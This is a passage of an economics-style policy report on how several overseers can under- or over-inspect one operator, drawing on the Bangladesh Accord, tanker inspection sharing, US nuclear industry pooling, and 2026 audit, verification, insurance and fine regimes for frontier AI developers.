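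Honest reporting requires that reporting a higher value never reduces a principal's own chance of benefiting. Each principal then pays only for the extra chance of success its own report creates, which can leave the broker short of money. In an example from the paper, two principals each value success at 1, and one agent can guarantee it at a cost of 1. Either report alone is enough for the project to go ahead, so neither principal's report changes the outcome, neither pays anything, and the broker must cover the full cost.

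Accepting such deficits allows the scheme to guarantee a constant fraction of its benchmark, the total value the principals could get if the agents' budget equalled the sum of their values. The constants in the proof multiply to roughly 6,200 even under favourable assumptions, so the guaranteed fraction is tiny. The scheme may do far better in practice, but the paper doesn't test this. The measure also counts only the principals' benefits, not the agents' costs of doing the work.

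If the broker must balance its budget, any scheme with n agents, even a randomised one, achieves less than 2/n of this benchmark in at least one case. With twenty agents, that is less than a tenth.

Shi and colleagues get a better guarantee by comparing their scheme with a less demanding benchmark. A broker assigns each principal to one of two groups by coin toss, then works out the most that a single price could raise from each group. Suppose, for example, that members of the first group value success at 10, 5 and 3, and members of the second at 7 and 4. A single price could raise at most 10 from the first group and 8 from the second. The broker takes the lower figure, 8, as its budget and collects it from the first group, where a single price could raise more. All three members can afford an equal share of 2.67. The broker excludes the second group, although success is worth a combined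 11 to its two members.

The benchmark's budget in this case is only a quarter of what a single price could raise from at least two principals. The guarantee relative to this benchmark weakens slowly, with the logarithm of the number of principals, and doesn't depend on the number of agents.

A broker can't exclude an overseer from the benefit of a safe year, but it could withhold audit findings or certificates. The results also assume that each agent's cost is public and that an agent never adds more to a team than it would achieve alone. The second assumption rules out safety programmes that work only if several parties do their part, which is where a coordinator would be most useful.

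### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What someone must know | What someone must enforce | Effort in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Each overseer's stake, to divide the cost | Contributions and a ban on private deals | Joint level |
| Matching fund | How many overseers pay and how the developer's costs rise | Honest accounts of payments, and a levy or tax | Joint level or above |
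| VCG contract | The developer's costs and the odds for every action | Charges on the developer | Full-information level, if the developer accepts |
| Randomised broker | What each agent's work costs and contributes | Exclusion of overseers who don't pay | No useful guarantee |

For two or three overseers with similar stakes, a merger that takes effect only if everyone signs seems the most practical, because it requires the least knowledge of the developer. With more overseers, some will probably hold out, so a modest match financed by a levy looks better if a public authority can collect the money and check the payments. VCG contracts deal with hidden stakes, which the other two remedies don't, but they usually require the power to charge the developer. When the developer is risk-neutral, overseers with that power already have reason to pass on their whole stakes, so an intermediary would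 have much less to correct.

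## Separate and pooled oversight in garment factories, oil tankers and nuclear plants

Clothing brands, oil companies and American electricity utilities have all partly replaced separate oversight with joint oversight. The factory, tanker or reactor operator they oversee corresponds to the developer in the models.

| Operator | Main overseers | What they can threaten | What they pooled | What stayed separate |
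|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garment factory in Bangladesh | Brands that buy from it, the government | Loss of orders | Inspections, published results and the threat to stop buying | Money for repairs |
| Oil tanker | Flag state, classification society, port states, insurers, oil companies | Detention, loss of certificates or insurance, loss of cargo | Inspection reports | The decision to hire the ship |
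| American nuclear plant | Federal regulator, state commissions, insurer, other utilities | Shutdown, lower income, higher premiums | Inspections by the industry, and insurance | Federal and state regulation |

Overseers pooled inspections more readily than money. Pooling also tended to follow a disaster, along with stricter rules and more public attention, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of pooling from the effects of these other changes.

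### Separate audits before Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports that many large buyers had until then monitored their Bangladeshi suppliers through their own programmes. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) points out that when buyers audit separately, a factory with many customers may not mind losing one, and auditing is slow and expensive for each buyer.

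Any brand that bought from a factory in a building could have commissioned a structural survey, which would have benefited every other brand buying there. Free-riding may therefore explain why audits at the time seldom covered structural safety. But brands could just as well have thought that this was the government's job. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how thoroughly brands inspected factories they shared with how thoroughly they inspected factories that supplied only them. Neither Boudreau nor Caro and colleagues make that comparison.

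*Supplier Centrality and Auditing Priority in Socially-Responsible Supply Chains*, a theoretical paper, models two competing buyers that each have one supplier of their own, share a third, and can't audit every supplier. In equilibrium they avoid auditing the shared supplier, although doing so would raise their combined profit. Cooperation between the buyers corrects this. The likely reason they avoid it is that auditing the shared supplier also protects a competitor, so a buyer has less reason to share the benefit than an insurer or regulator would.

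### What the Bangladesh Accord pooled

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and trade unions, dated less than three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse. Forty brands signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

The Accord put all inspections under one safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. A brand's own inspections could count if the brand gave the inspector full access to the findings, but the inspector's team still had to visit the factory at least once. Managers, workers' representatives and brands received each report within two weeks of the inspection, and the public within six.

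Brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Purchases are much easier to check than how much a brand cares about safety, so a brand couldn't lower its fee by pretending not to care. But a brand with a lot to lose from a scandal paid no more than an obscure one that bought the same amount.

The contract required every brand that used a factory to insist on repairs, even if its own orders were small. If the factory refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying. But brands had to make repairs affordable, through prices, loans, joint investment or direct payment, only at their larger or long-term suppliers and at factories that inspectors judged high-risk. Brands with little at stake in a factory therefore had to join in the threat but could often avoid paying, as small overseers do in Lefebvre and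 Martimort's model.

The contract also didn't divide a shared factory's repair bill among the brands that bought from it. Each brand could hope that another would offer the factory a loan or a better price, and the Accord kept secret which brands bought from which factory and how much. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and they brought two cases over repairs and their financing. In January 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. These cases suggest that payment was a weak point, but two cases among some 200 brands can't show how common the problem was.

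Brands also promised to maintain their order volumes for two years at suppliers that complied, as long as the business remained viable. Factory owners want assurance that they will still have customers after spending heavily on a new staircase.

Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration. Twenty-nine companies, mostly North American, instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered between 600 and 700 factories. Boudreau reports that a factory that failed to comply with an Alliance programme lost all 29 customers at once, and that 179 factories did so in five and a half years.

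Some factories supplied both groups, so they could have been inspected twice or not at all. The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016) states that at 274 of them, the Alliance made the first inspection and the Accord followed up on the repairs.

### Hazards found and repaired

The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) states that by May 2017 factories had reported or inspectors had verified repairs for 77 percent of the hazards found in first inspections, but only 61 factories had completed all their repairs. A later report, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, put the figures at 81 percent and 107 factories. In FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, a Bangladeshi manufacturer, who has an interest in the industry's reputation, writes that inspectors had found more than 122,000 violations by October 2018 and that factories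 had corrected around 90 percent. He credits a combination of regulation, pressure from buyers, public scrutiny and enforceable rules.

The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council is now responsible for inspections. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories up to the end of June 2026. Inspectors had verified repairs for 81 percent of them, and factories claimed to have repaired another 7 percent. Nearly 30,000 hazards, or about 17 per factory, had no verified repair. The council changed its method in January 2026, so the difference between 90 and 81 percent doesn't show a decline in repairs.

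Inspectors found more than 60,000 of these hazards on later visits. Some must have appeared as factories expanded or equipment aged, and others may have been there all along. Either way, a single thorough inspection would have left many hazards unrepaired.

Verification can also be the bottleneck. Factories say they have dealt with 73 percent of 23,871 faults in their boilers, but the council has verified only 13 percent, because its regular follow-up visits to boilers began only in June 2025. It had made more progress on the 641 boilers with critical faults, of which about half were repaired and the rest were out of use.

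These figures count hazards, not accidents, and no comparable figures exist for the separate audits that came before. The most informative number is probably the 95,912 hazards found in first inspections. Inspectors would have found far fewer if the earlier audits had covered fire, wiring and structure well. Separate oversight had therefore left many hazards in place, though the number can't show whether brands had been waiting for one another to act or had never thought to look.

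The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath used labour surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi manufacturing, and found that conditions in garments improved after the Rana Plaza collapse. But garment workers also got a higher minimum wage, and brands became more reluctant to use small subcontractors, so the comparison measures the whole response to the collapse.

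Lawler (2026), in *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*, reports that 300 brands now take part in the wider scheme, which includes Pakistan. The Bangladeshi agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* describes preparations for renewal talks. Pooling has not caught on elsewhere. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* finds that buyers still rely heavily on their own audits and that no alternative has grown to a significant scale. This is consistent with each brand preferring to stay outside while others pool, but brands may simply dislike contracts that unions can enforce.

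### Joint audits and shared findings in theory

Brands can pool their inspections by paying for one audit together, or they can audit separately and share the results. Caro and colleagues compare both arrangements with separate audits whose results are not shared, for two identical buyers and one factory.

The factory complies with the safety rules with probability x, which costs it γx². Each buyer's audit detects a violation with probability z, at a cost of αz². If a buyer catches the factory, the factory loses the payment w and suffers a further loss g from the end of the contract. If a buyer misses a violation, it expects damage from the scandal that exceeds its profit on the sale by D. With separate audits, the factory and the buyers choose:

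x = 2rz and z = D(1 − x)/(2α)

where r = (w + g)/(2γ) measures how strongly a lost customer motivates the factory. Together these give:

x = rD/(α + rD)

With a joint audit, the buyers split the cost and both stop buying if the factory fails. Compliance is then:

x = 2rD/(α + 2rD)

This is the first formula with α/2 in place of α, so in this model a joint audit has the same effect as halving the cost of auditing. The collective penalty adds no further deterrence, because for a given z, the factory loses as many customers on average from two audits that each put one customer at risk as from one audit that puts both at risk. The gain in the formulas comes entirely from not paying for the same audit twice, although Caro and colleagues present the joint audit as a remedy for weak penalties as well as for high costs.

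When buyers audit separately and share findings, the collective penalty does matter, because a factory that fails either audit loses both customers. But each buyer also has a reason to leave the auditing to the other. The table applies Caro and colleagues' formulas to one of their sets of prices and costs (w = 900, g = 1,000, γ = 1,500 and D = 100).

| Audit cost α | Compliance, separate | Compliance, shared findings | Compliance, joint | Each buyer's z, separate | Each buyer's z, shared findings |
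|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Sharing findings always makes each buyer audit less, but it makes the factory less safe only when auditing costs less than 17.6 in this example. When audits are cheap, each buyer expects the other to catch most violations, so its own audit adds little, whereas when audits are expensive, the other buyer misses many violations and leaves more to find. If r is above about 0.81, sharing never lowers compliance.

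The factory does worst under a joint audit. When α is 50, its profit falls from 592 to 420, while each buyer gains about 156. The buyers could therefore pay the factory enough to make it better off too, which was the purpose of the Accord's clause on affordable repairs. Caro and colleagues also find that compliance rises if buyers share the cost of complying, but that sharing it raises the buyers' own profit only when auditing is expensive. So buyers may well agree to joint audits and still resist paying for repairs.

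Real brands also compete. Fang and Cho (2020), in *Cooperative approaches to managing suppliers*, study joint audits and shared audit findings in a market with many firms. Firms have a reason to cooperate when one firm's scandal hurts the others, for example because shoppers turn against all clothes from Bangladesh. When shoppers switch to another brand instead, firms gain from a competitor's scandal, and neither joint audits nor shared findings necessarily improve safety. Fang and Cho therefore advise monitoring how much effort firms put into auditing once they cooperate, especially where competition is fierce.

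*Supplier Audit Information Sharing and Responsible Sourcing* points out that Caro and colleagues' model assumes a buyer drops any supplier that fails an audit, even if consumers would probably never have heard of the violation. A buyer free to keep such a supplier might prefer not to know about the violation. The model also leaves out deception, though Caro and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Plambeck and Taylor in which a factory that can hide evidence from auditors may do more harm when a buyer puts pressure on it. A factory that had learned to deceive a pooled audit would mislead every buyer at once.

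### An experiment with safety committees

Boudreau ran a randomised experiment on pooled enforcement. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a committee of managers and workers that assesses risks and investigates accidents, but the government rarely enforced it. The 29 Alliance companies agreed to enforce it themselves. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories to start the enforcement programme immediately, while the other 43 waited. The Alliance trained committee members for two days and then monitored the committees closely for six months. Factories that did not comply risked suspension.

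After three or four months, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the first group, a small effect compared with how much factories normally differ from one another. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16. In the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15 percent. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones, and Boudreau attributes the rise to better reporting. There was no measurable harm to wages, employment or productivity.

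A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the factories were still complying better, but their advantage on the safety index was no longer statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that buyers acting together can change what happens inside a factory, but it doesn't compare pooled with separate enforcement. The factories that waited had the same 29 customers, who already enforced their other safety programmes jointly. The Alliance also helped to fund the study, though it had no right to review or block it.

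Boudreau found that badly managed factories did not improve and that their workers became less satisfied, which goes against the free-riding account. Those factories faced the same collective threat as the others, so they seem to have lacked the ability to comply rather than the incentive. Pooling adds incentive, so it would do little for them.

A single buyer is sometimes strong enough to get factories to improve without a coalition, at least at suppliers that care about keeping its business. Boudreau cites a 2019 study by Amengual and Distelhorst, which found that factories supplying the clothing company Gap improved after a failing audit grade if they also risked losing orders.

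### Oil tankers and the report that everyone reads

A tanker has more kinds of overseer than a garment factory. The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, is responsible for enforcing international rules. The owner pays a private firm, called a classification society, to certify the hull and machinery, and can hardly get insurance without that certificate. Countries whose ports the ship visits can detain it, and an oil company can refuse to hire it.

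In the early 1990s, many oil companies sent their own inspectors to tankers, often to the same ones. Their trade body, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum, launched the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) in 1993. A company that inspects a tanker puts the report in a common database, where other members can buy it for a small fee and the ship's operator can reply to the criticisms. The forum doesn't pass or fail ships, and each company still decides whether to hire them. SIRE therefore resembles Caro and colleagues' shared audits, but has no collective penalty.

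The oil companies set up the programme largely because they were inspecting ships too often. This doesn't rule out free-riding, since the inspection game earlier in the report produces both duplicated and missed inspections. But crews complained about repeated visits, and a ship that nobody had inspected could seldom get work from a major oil company.

SIRE also avoids the usual temptation for each oil company to wait for another's inspection. A tanker's operator needs a recent report to win business, so it asks an oil company for an inspection and normally pays for it. This gives the operator some control, because it can choose which company to ask and when.

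Until September 2024, inspectors used much the same questionnaire for every tanker of a given type, so crews could rehearse for it, as banks prepare for a predictable examination. Its replacement, SIRE 2.0, draws a different set of questions for each inspection, partly based on the ship's own risks. Inspectors now record answers on a tablet during the inspection and look more closely at how the crew works. Large spills are so rare that two years is too short to tell whether the new system prevents them.

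Ports pooled their inspections a decade before the oil companies did. After the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in 1978, European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships to a common standard and share the results. Since 2011 they have rewarded ships with good records by inspecting them less often.

SIRE can explain at most part of the long-run fall in large tanker spills. According to the industry's spill-response body, ITOPF, tankers averaged about 25 large spills a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. Two-thirds of that fall came before SIRE existed. New tankers also had to have double hulls from the 1990s, and governments sped up the phase-out of single-hulled ones after the *Erika* disaster in 1999 and the *Prestige* disaster in 2002.

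Studies of individual ships are more informative. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) analysed more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, along with inspections by American and Australian port authorities and by three industry schemes. They estimated how much an inspection lowered a ship's risk of total loss. A port authority inspection saved between $70,000 and $190,000 on average, and industry inspections saved more, especially on tankers. The median saving from a port authority inspection was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of risky ships accounted for much of the benefit.

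Authorities select many ships for inspection because the ships look dangerous. This makes inspections appear less useful than they are, and a statistical model can correct for it only as far as the data include what the inspectors saw. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found in Swedish records that ships had far fewer faults at their second inspection than at their first. Some of that improvement might have happened without the first inspection, because a ship in unusually poor condition has more room to improve.

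Neither study tests whether pooling raised or lowered safety, but both suggest that inspections by an additional type of overseer were still worth having. This is evidence against the extra visits being pure duplication. It is also consistent with overseers as a group inspecting too little.

The *Erika* shows how several overseers can fail without free-riding. The tanker broke in two off Brittany with valid certificates from a classification society and approval from the oil company Total. Corrosion had weakened the structure inside the tanks, which an inspector can't easily examine on a short visit to a working tanker. If every inspector misses the same defect, sharing reports makes them wrongly confident that the ship is safe.

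French courts convicted Total as well as the ship's owner, manager and classification society. In the first judgment, in 2008, the court faulted Total for carelessness in a voluntary inspection. Such a rule gives an oil company a strong reason to inspect properly, but it could also discourage the company from inspecting at all.

### Nuclear plants and their shared insurer

American utilities pooled more of their oversight than the oil companies did. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, where the same kind of failure contributed to the partial meltdown of March 1979. By the end of that year the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a reactor joined.

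About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to a plant for about two weeks. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the utilities' chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought much of its power came from embarrassment in front of peers.

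The financial incentive comes through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. It covers damage to the plant and the cost of replacement electricity during a long outage. A utility must belong to INPO to get this cover, and the INPO grade affects its premium. In the models' terms, NEIL pools stakes that separate insurers would have divided. The plants face a single premium based on one inspection, instead of small discounts from several insurers that might each leave the inspecting to the others.

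The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stayed outside the pool and continued to inspect plants itself, but it relied on INPO in some areas, such as accrediting training programmes. Tying NEIL's premiums to INPO's grades could make plant staff less open with INPO's teams. The commission saw the same risk in state rewards tied to its own ratings. Keeping INPO's reports confidential makes admitting a fault less embarrassing but doesn't remove the effect on the premium. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are fair.

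INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change the plant's leadership, and senior executives left in 1988. The regulator, which was outside the INPO pool, made the first effective threat, and peer pressure through INPO added to it. INPO probably could not have achieved as much without the shutdown.

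American reactors have improved a great deal since 1979. They produced under 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. But INPO, NEIL and much stricter federal rules all arrived within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Every utility also joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison.

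The safety gains after the reactor sales described earlier are a partial check on how much pooled oversight had achieved. INPO inspected plants whether or not a utility had sold them, so pooled oversight had left room for improvement, and an owner's own interest in a well-run plant still made a difference.

Every nuclear utility joined INPO, even though the free-riding account predicts that those with little at stake would let the others pay. But utilities had unusual reasons to join. Since 1975, federal law has required all of them to share the cost of compensating victims when damages from an accident at any plant exceed the owner's insurance, so each has a financial stake in every other plant. They also feared harsher regulation, and those that stayed out would have lost NEIL's cover. We therefore can't infer much from INPO about what overseers do when they can stay out without losing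 anything.

Davis-Besse had another safety failure in 2002, when workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin lining. The damage had developed over several years, during which both the regulator and INPO visited the plant. Both relied heavily on what the plant's staff told them, so the second overseer added much less protection than an independent one would have.

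## AI developers and their overseers in 2026

State governments, the European Commission, private auditors, government testers, insurers and large customers all have some influence over the same few companies that develop the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Much of this oversight is new and parts of it don't start until 2028, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

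### Audits that the developer buys

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A developer is large if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and its corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

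A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The audit therefore mainly tests whether the developer kept its promises, and a developer that promises little has fewer promises it could break.

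The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit makes some of the developer's effort visible so that others can act on it, but doesn't itself reward or charge the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy, which any insurer, customer or other state can use without paying for an audit of its own.

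Making the developer pay for inspections would reduce free-riding among overseers, but duplicated inspections would largely replace missed ones. In the earlier example with five overseers, no overseer inspected in 13 percent of cases. If the developer paid 95 percent of the cost, that share would fall to 0.3 percent, and the average number of inspections would double from 1.7 to 3.4.

Both Illinois and California have tried to limit duplication. A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following equivalent federal rules, if the state has approved them. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that those rules must include independent audits, a condition that California and New York don't impose. California's SB 813, according to the text on GovBuddy, requires the state to accept audits that a developer has already bought for similar purposes,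 where practicable.

Even with the ban on fees that depend on results, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client that has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year. Ignoring interest, it can expect another $9 million from that client. If a critical report raises this year's chance of losing the client to 50 percent, the figure drops to $5 million, so being strict costs the auditor an expected $4 million.

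The law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. A shortage would help auditors stand up to a client if other developers wanted to hire them. But few developers are large enough to need an audit, so an auditor that lost a client might struggle to replace it.

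### Certificates that count in court

California relies on certificates that developers can choose to seek. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for independent verification organisations, which can charge the developers they assess as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A companion law covers the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). CIO Dive describes a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

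SB 813 became much weaker as it passed through the legislature. In one draft, recorded by CalMatters, courts would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments in August that dropped plans for a state safety commission and state standards. It still thought a Californian scheme for verifiers was premature.

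Legal protection rewards the developer for passing an audit but reduces its losses after an incident. In the running example, a developer that could pay damages of 0.20 chose effort of 0.36 when two overseers also offered rewards. With complete protection from those damages, it would choose 0.30. The certificate would therefore have to add at least 0.06 of effort to make up for the lost deterrence. It might if verifiers could check most of the work that matters. The final Californian law offers a smaller reward but leaves more of the deterrent in place.

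### Fines, bans and voluntary testing

In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same limits, and California's maximum is $1 million. A developer that repeatedly broke similar rules in all three states would risk at most $7 million for each repeat violation. Operating in Illinois without filing the required disclosure statement can cost $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The daily charge comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company the rule covers.

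The Illinois fines are for failing to publish or report something, making false statements or breaking the developer's own framework, not for causing an accident. They can make a developer file a report on time, but they are too small to make it do expensive safety work. If breaking a promise in its framework would save a developer $20 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't stop it even if the developer were sure to be fined, though bad publicity might.

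Latham & Watkins describes the three states' thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk as essentially the same. The states therefore want much the same safety work, which is a condition for free-riding. An investigation by one state's attorney general would also protect residents of the other two, but only the investigating state would pay for it.

Fines in the European Union can be far larger. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could owe $300 million, a hundred times the highest single fine in Illinois. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

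Keeping a model off the market can be a heavier penalty than any fine because it isn't limited by the developer's funds, and it takes effect before the model causes harm. In a June 2026 essay quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that government should block the release of models that fail safety tests. He wants qualified outsiders to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

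*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes another way to control access, which Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers would register their frontier models with the government, and commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered one. Suspending a registration would then quickly stop a model's use. Even a small customer with little at stake would have to check the registration, whereas in the theoretical models overseers with small stakes tend to drop out. Registration would require only disclosure, so by itself it wouldn't reward a developer for being safer.

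The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to examine some new models before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step.

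In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Evaluators with good access could reduce the shortfall in safety by making developers' effort easier to observe.

Other overseers may not learn what evaluators find, even when the evaluators have access. Anthropic's proposed rules, which the Assembly analysis also quotes, would give evaluators the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. The evaluators would then publish a review, including whether they agree with the developer's risk assessment. Confidential details would stay secret, but the developer generally couldn't stop the evaluators from publishing their concerns. Without a legal requirement,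 though, a developer can end the arrangement when it dislikes the findings.

### Which incentives the models describe

| Overseer | What the developer may gain or lose | Type of incentive | Who pays for the checking | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the Illinois Act | A good or bad public report | Information | Developer | Catastrophic risk |
| Attorney general of Illinois | Up to $3 million per violation | Charge | State | Catastrophic risk |
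| Californian verifier | Evidence of care in a lawsuit | Reward | Developer | Risks of the assessed system |
| European Commission | A fine or loss of the market | Charge or condition of access | Mostly the public | Systemic risk and legal duties |
| Federal testers | Warnings about faults, official goodwill | Voluntary | Mostly the public | Security |
| Insurer | A discount, or no cover | Reward or condition of cover | Insurer or developer | Claims |
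| Large customer | A contract | Reward or condition of sale | Customer or developer | Reliability and its own losses |

The model with non-negative payments fits insurance discounts, customers' contracts, legal protection for certified firms and bounties paid to the developer. In most existing AI bounties, however, developers pay outside researchers. The model doesn't fit fines, bans or audits that the developer pays for.

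The concerns in the last column only partly overlap, and insurers in particular may reward different work than regulators do. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, uses the example of Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued Google for $110 million over false statements in AI-generated search results. An insurer worried about such claims would reward accuracy. Work on accuracy may take engineers away from work on catastrophic risks, or it may give them tools that help with both.

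Some insurers may not reward safety work at all. Riedenstein reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. When an insurer withdraws, the developer no longer gets a discount for safety work but has to bear the loss from such mistakes itself, so the effect on safety depends on how much the developer can pay.

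Suppose an insurer and a regulator each have a stake of 0.5, the insurer covers all the developer's losses, and both can only offer rewards. Effort is then 0.30, as in the running example. If the insurer excludes AI and the developer can pay only 0.1 of the loss, effort falls to 0.27. If the developer can pay the whole 0.5, effort rises to 0.45. The break-even point comes when it can pay a third of the loss that the insurer used to cover. (This leaves out any safeguards that the insurer could have checked and required.)

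### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

The main dispute over private oversight is whether verifiers or insurers should do it. In Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, governments would license private regulators, and developers would have to buy their services. She expects this to attract private investment and innovation in regulating AI. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules quickly go out of date. They add that private verifiers are closer to the technology and would compete to improve their methods.

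The idea has spread beyond California. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and that their certificates will help a company in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

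The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, giving verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. When cover is compulsory, an insurer can charge careless developers more as well as reward careful ones.

Developers would choose their insurers too, and might look for a lenient one, but a lenient insurer eventually has to pay the claims. This disciplines insurers well when accidents are common enough to expose bad judgement within a few years, but poorly when the risk is a rare catastrophe, because an insurer that charged a careless developer too little could easily look successful for a decade.

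A policy also caps what the insurer pays. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would bear less than a hundredth of one percent of a loss that size. It would pay the same amount whether the catastrophe cost $1 billion or ten thousand times as much.

Verifiers could help where insurers have too little at stake, if someone other than the developer chooses them. A law could require developers to buy insurance and let the insurer choose the verifier. The verifier's client would then be the insurer, which would lose money if the verifier missed a fault. Government would still have to deal with losses above the policy limit. Compulsory insurance looks better suited than verification to frequent, moderate losses, but neither gives a private overseer enough at stake in a catastrophe.

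To fill that gap, Friedman proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would pay the rest, each in proportion to a measure of its own riskiness. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, and they might set up a mutual insurer, as large American law firms have done.

The proposal would work much better with the mutual insurer than without it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1, the developer could pay only 0.2, and four rivals would split the remaining 0.8 equally. If each rival can offer the developer only its own reward for staying safe, none pays anything, and effort is 0.18, the same as if the rivals had no liability. A mutual insurer that held all four stakes would pay the developer 0.3 after a safe outcome, and effort would be 0.45. American nuclear utilities, which also share liability, have such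 an insurer.

### Models written for AI

Economists and computer scientists have modelled incentives for AI safety. The three models below deal with how to pay auditors and how safety work is divided between developers, but they don't test common agency.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants careful auditors but can't tell them from careless ones. Careful auditing costs more, and only careful auditors catch unsafe companies. Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to take risks that would help them win a race to develop a new capability. Auditors and companies copy strategies that have worked for others, and the model shows which strategies spread.

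Paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies turns out to be a mistake. Suppose careful auditing costs 1 per client, catches half of all unsafe companies and earns 4 for each catch. The auditor then breaks even only if at least half its clients are unsafe. But companies that know their auditor is careful behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1 per client. Careful auditing dies out because it works. (These payments and the catch rate are invented.)

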